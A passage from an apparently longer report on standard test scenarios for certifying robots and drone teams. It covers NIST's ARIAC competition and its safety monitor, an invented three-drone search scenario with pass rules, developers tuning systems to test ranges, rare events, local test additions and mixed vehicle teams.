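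NIST has put strict tests inside a competition. At a rescue contest in Nagoya in 2017, organisers spread more than 35 test methods through a maze of 400 square metres, according to RoboCup (2021). Some were single tests, and others formed part of a search for simulated victims, so the organisers could measure particular abilities and see whether a robot could combine them. *Using competitions to advance the development of standard test methods* (2012) argues that contests also improve the tests, because unusual new robots reveal weaknesses in the apparatus.

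### A factory competition with a safety monitor

NIST's Agile Robotics for Industrial Automation Competition (ARIAC) avoids the cost of repeating physical trials by running in simulation. Each team writes a control program for a warehouse with a floor robot, a robot hanging from a gantry, and four automated vehicles. The program has to collect parts into kits, assemble products and move parts from place to place. It also has to recover from problems, such as a dropped part, without help from an operator (Harrison, Downs and Schlenoff, 2018, *The Agile Robotics for Industrial Automation Competition*). According to NIST's *ARIAC 2025*, the results help shape standard measures and test methods.

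The ARIAC competition's score measures how well a program performs its tasks. In *Runtime Verification of the ARIAC competition*, Ferrando, Kootbally and colleagues ask whether a robot can be safe as well as agile. They added a runtime monitor that checks the distance between the gantry robot and a person. Farrell and colleagues trace the monitor's limits to standards for robots that work alongside people.

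An invented example shows how such a limit might work. A person walks towards the robot at 1.6 metres per second while the robot approaches at 1 metre per second. The robot takes 0.2 seconds to react and another 0.5 seconds to brake to a stop. In that time the person covers 1.12 metres and the robot 0.45, so the robot must start reacting while they are at least 1.57 metres apart.

Without the monitor, a program that often broke this limit could win by finishing its kits quickly. A standard scenario therefore needs to measure safety as well as performance. However, ARIAC does not show whether independently developed robots can cooperate, because one team's program controls all the machines.

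### A standard scenario for three drones

None of these tests covers a team that loses a member and a radio link at the same time. A standard scenario for this case might look as follows, with all values invented.

Drones A, B and C search a field of 600 by 600 metres, divided into 36 equal sectors. Each drone starts with 12 sectors and takes a minute to search each one. The drones can normally relay each other's messages, as in the mesh networks that the Technology Innovation Institute's *A Testing Framework for E2E Zero Trust, Secure, Resilient, and Safe Autonomous System Platform* favours for drone fleets. During the search, C stops flying and transmitting, and the direct link between A and B fails. Either failure alone would leave A and B in contact, but together they cut A and B off from each other.

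| Item | Value or range |
|---|---|
| Start | All drones at one corner, with full batteries and the same map |
| Loss of C | 3–9 minutes after the start, without warning |
| Loss of the link between A and B | Begins up to a minute before or after the loss of C, and lasts 1–4 minutes |
| Other messages | 0–20% lost, with delays of up to half a second |
| Wind | 0–8 m/s |
| Behaviour of others | The operator does not intervene, and the ground station does not relay messages |
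| Measurements | A tracking system independent of the drones records their positions and the ground their cameras have covered |

A and B must never come within 10 metres of each other in the air, and the team must cover all 36 sectors within 18 minutes. To pass, the team must maintain the 10-metre separation in all 300 simulated runs and meet the time limit in at least 285. The authority draws the 300 sets of values at random from the ranges and runs them on a simulator accredited for this purpose. The team then makes ten flights over a real field to check the simulator.

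The time limit is meant to be achievable but demanding. If C fails after three minutes, 27 sectors remain, and two drones that divide them well can finish by minute 17. If A and B each take over all nine of C's sectors, they finish at minute 21 and fail. They might also reach the first of those sectors at the same time, which would test the distance rule. If C fails after minute 6, even complete duplication takes no more than 18 minutes. A program that duplicates C's sectors would therefore fail about half the runs, far more than the 15 allowed.

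The rule counts sectors rather than people found. C leaves at most nine of the 36 sectors unsearched, so a program that ignored those sectors would still fly over a randomly placed person at least three times out of four.

The distance rule is hard to pass by luck, but it can reject a fairly good team. A team with one close approach per 1,000 runs would fail it about a quarter of the time. A team that finishes on time in exactly 95 per cent of runs would pass the time rule in only slightly more than half of its attempts, so sensible developers would aim for 97 per cent or more.

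### Tuning to the test

Once a test is public, developers can tune their systems to it, as carmakers could with fixed driving tests. NIST (2026) describes a worldwide leaderboard for robot tasks, such as putting a peg into smaller and smaller holes, where competitors can see their rank and adjust their robots to improve it. This does no harm if the robot becomes more skilful in general, but a robot that has only learned to handle these pegs would climb the leaderboard just as fast.

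To prevent this, the authority can publish the ranges but keep the 300 drawn cases secret until the test is over. Developers then have to prepare for the whole range. They can study the cases afterwards, and the next candidate gets a new draw. For a team that finishes on time in 95 per cent of runs, the random draw would typically shift the score by only about 1.3 percentage points.

But developers can also tune their systems to the ranges. In the three-drone scenario, the link always returns within five minutes of C's failure. Developers could therefore program A and B to finish their own sectors, wait for the link, and then divide C's between them. This would take at most 17 minutes, so the team would pass every time. In a real search where the link never came back, A and B would hover until their batteries ran low and leave C's sectors unsearched. The authority could add outages that last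 until the end of the run, but developers might find another regularity to exploit.

### Rare events and local conditions

A fixed list of scenarios leaves out events that nobody expected. For example, none of the ten ICARUS scenarios involved landmines. Yet when the project sent a drone and its operator to help after the 2014 floods in Bosnia and Herzegovina, landslides had moved mines left from the 1990s war by up to 23 kilometres. In one flooded city, the operator could hardly find enough dry, open ground for take-off and landing.

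Researchers can fill gaps in a scenario library by adding new events as people report them, and platforms such as OpenCDA already have libraries that researchers can extend. But a scenario normally enters the library only after the event has happened. Suppose there are 200 kinds of rare event, each of which occurs on average once in ten years. Even if someone records every event, about 121 kinds (200 × e^(−0.5)) will still be missing after five years.

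Generative AI could propose some of these events before they occur. *A Survey on the Applications of Generative Artificial Intelligence in Automated Driving* (2025) finds that it has made generated driving scenarios much more realistic and varied, but that the field still lacks a standard way to evaluate them. Without one, a scenario library might fill up with situations that are impossible or that no system could survive.

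A growing library also makes old results harder to compare with new ones. A team that passed in 2027 was not tested on the scenarios added in 2029. The authority must either retest that team, which costs money, or let two teams hold the same certificate for passing different sets of scenarios.

A drone team that passes a test over a flat Belgian field may fail in a Norwegian valley, where mountains block the radio and snow hides the ground. The European method for testing drone detectors accounts for local differences by letting users add scenarios to a shared set of ten. The European standards bodies' agreement (CEN-CENELEC, 2024) lists prisons, airports and borders among the places the scenarios represent. Researchers tried the method in Greece, Belgium and Spain.

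Local additions to a shared list of scenarios work best when they are self-contained. Snow may affect every scenario on the list, so with 40 shared scenarios a Norwegian authority might need 40 more tests rather than one. If ten countries each added five scenarios, a maker selling in all of them would have to run 50 extra tests, and much of the benefit of mutual acceptance would disappear. China's driving standard already requires foreign carmakers to run extra tests suited to Chinese traffic. Countries with similar conditions could reduce the extra testing by sharing their additions.

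### What a pass means

A certificate may give people too much confidence. 300 drone runs without a close approach are still consistent with a true failure rate of nearly 1 per cent, as were the office robot's 300 approaches to closed doors. At that rate, a rescue service that flew 1,000 such missions a year would see almost ten close approaches. Real missions may also be harder than the test, because the authority draws its values evenly from the ranges rather than by how often they occur.

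Authorities can require a system to pass the standard scenarios before it operates, and still require a safety case for its particular use. As with the cloakroom swarm, a failure is stronger evidence than a pass. The jamming benchmark, for example, gives good reason to reject P1 for a convoy that might face jamming, but much weaker reason to trust Consensus on a real road.

It is hard to keep people from treating standard scenarios as the goal rather than a minimum requirement. Buyers may compare certificates without reading the safety cases, and a developer with a tight budget has little reason to improve anything the test does not measure. An authority could publish the scores and test conditions with each certificate, which would help careful buyers but also give developers another ranking to tune their systems for.

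### Mixed teams

With three identical drones, one version of the scenario is enough because it doesn't matter which drone fails. In a mixed team, the effect depends on which vehicle fails. If a plane, a rescue boat and a small drone work together at sea, losing the plane may break the radio connection, while losing the boat leaves no way to launch the capsule. The authority therefore needs three versions of the scenario, one for the loss of each vehicle, each with its own pass rule.

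The number grows quickly with the choice of robots. ICARUS had eight types. For a team of three, any of the eight could be the one that fails, and there are 36 possible pairs of survivors, counting pairs of the same type. That makes

8 × 36 = 288 versions.

If each type also has two versions of its software, there are 16 × 136 = 2,176 combinations. Some are pointless, such as an indoor drone with two boats, and computers could simulate the rest. Writing the rules would take more work, because someone has to decide what the surviving systems in each team should do.

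Testing pairs reduces the number of teams to test, as it did the number of cut-in tests. Eleven well-chosen teams of three can include all 28 pairs of different types, but some faults require a third member. In the drone scenario, A and B may work perfectly together, and each may work perfectly with C, but problems start when A and B have come to depend on C to relay their messages and then lose C.

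An authority could instead write the scenario in terms of roles, for example "the member that relays messages fails". The same text would apply to a plane, a boat or a drone, and to vehicles that nobody has built yet. The results would be harder to compare, because replacing a plane that covers a whole bay is a different task from replacing a drone that covers one field. The authority would still have to set a separate time limit for each kind of team.
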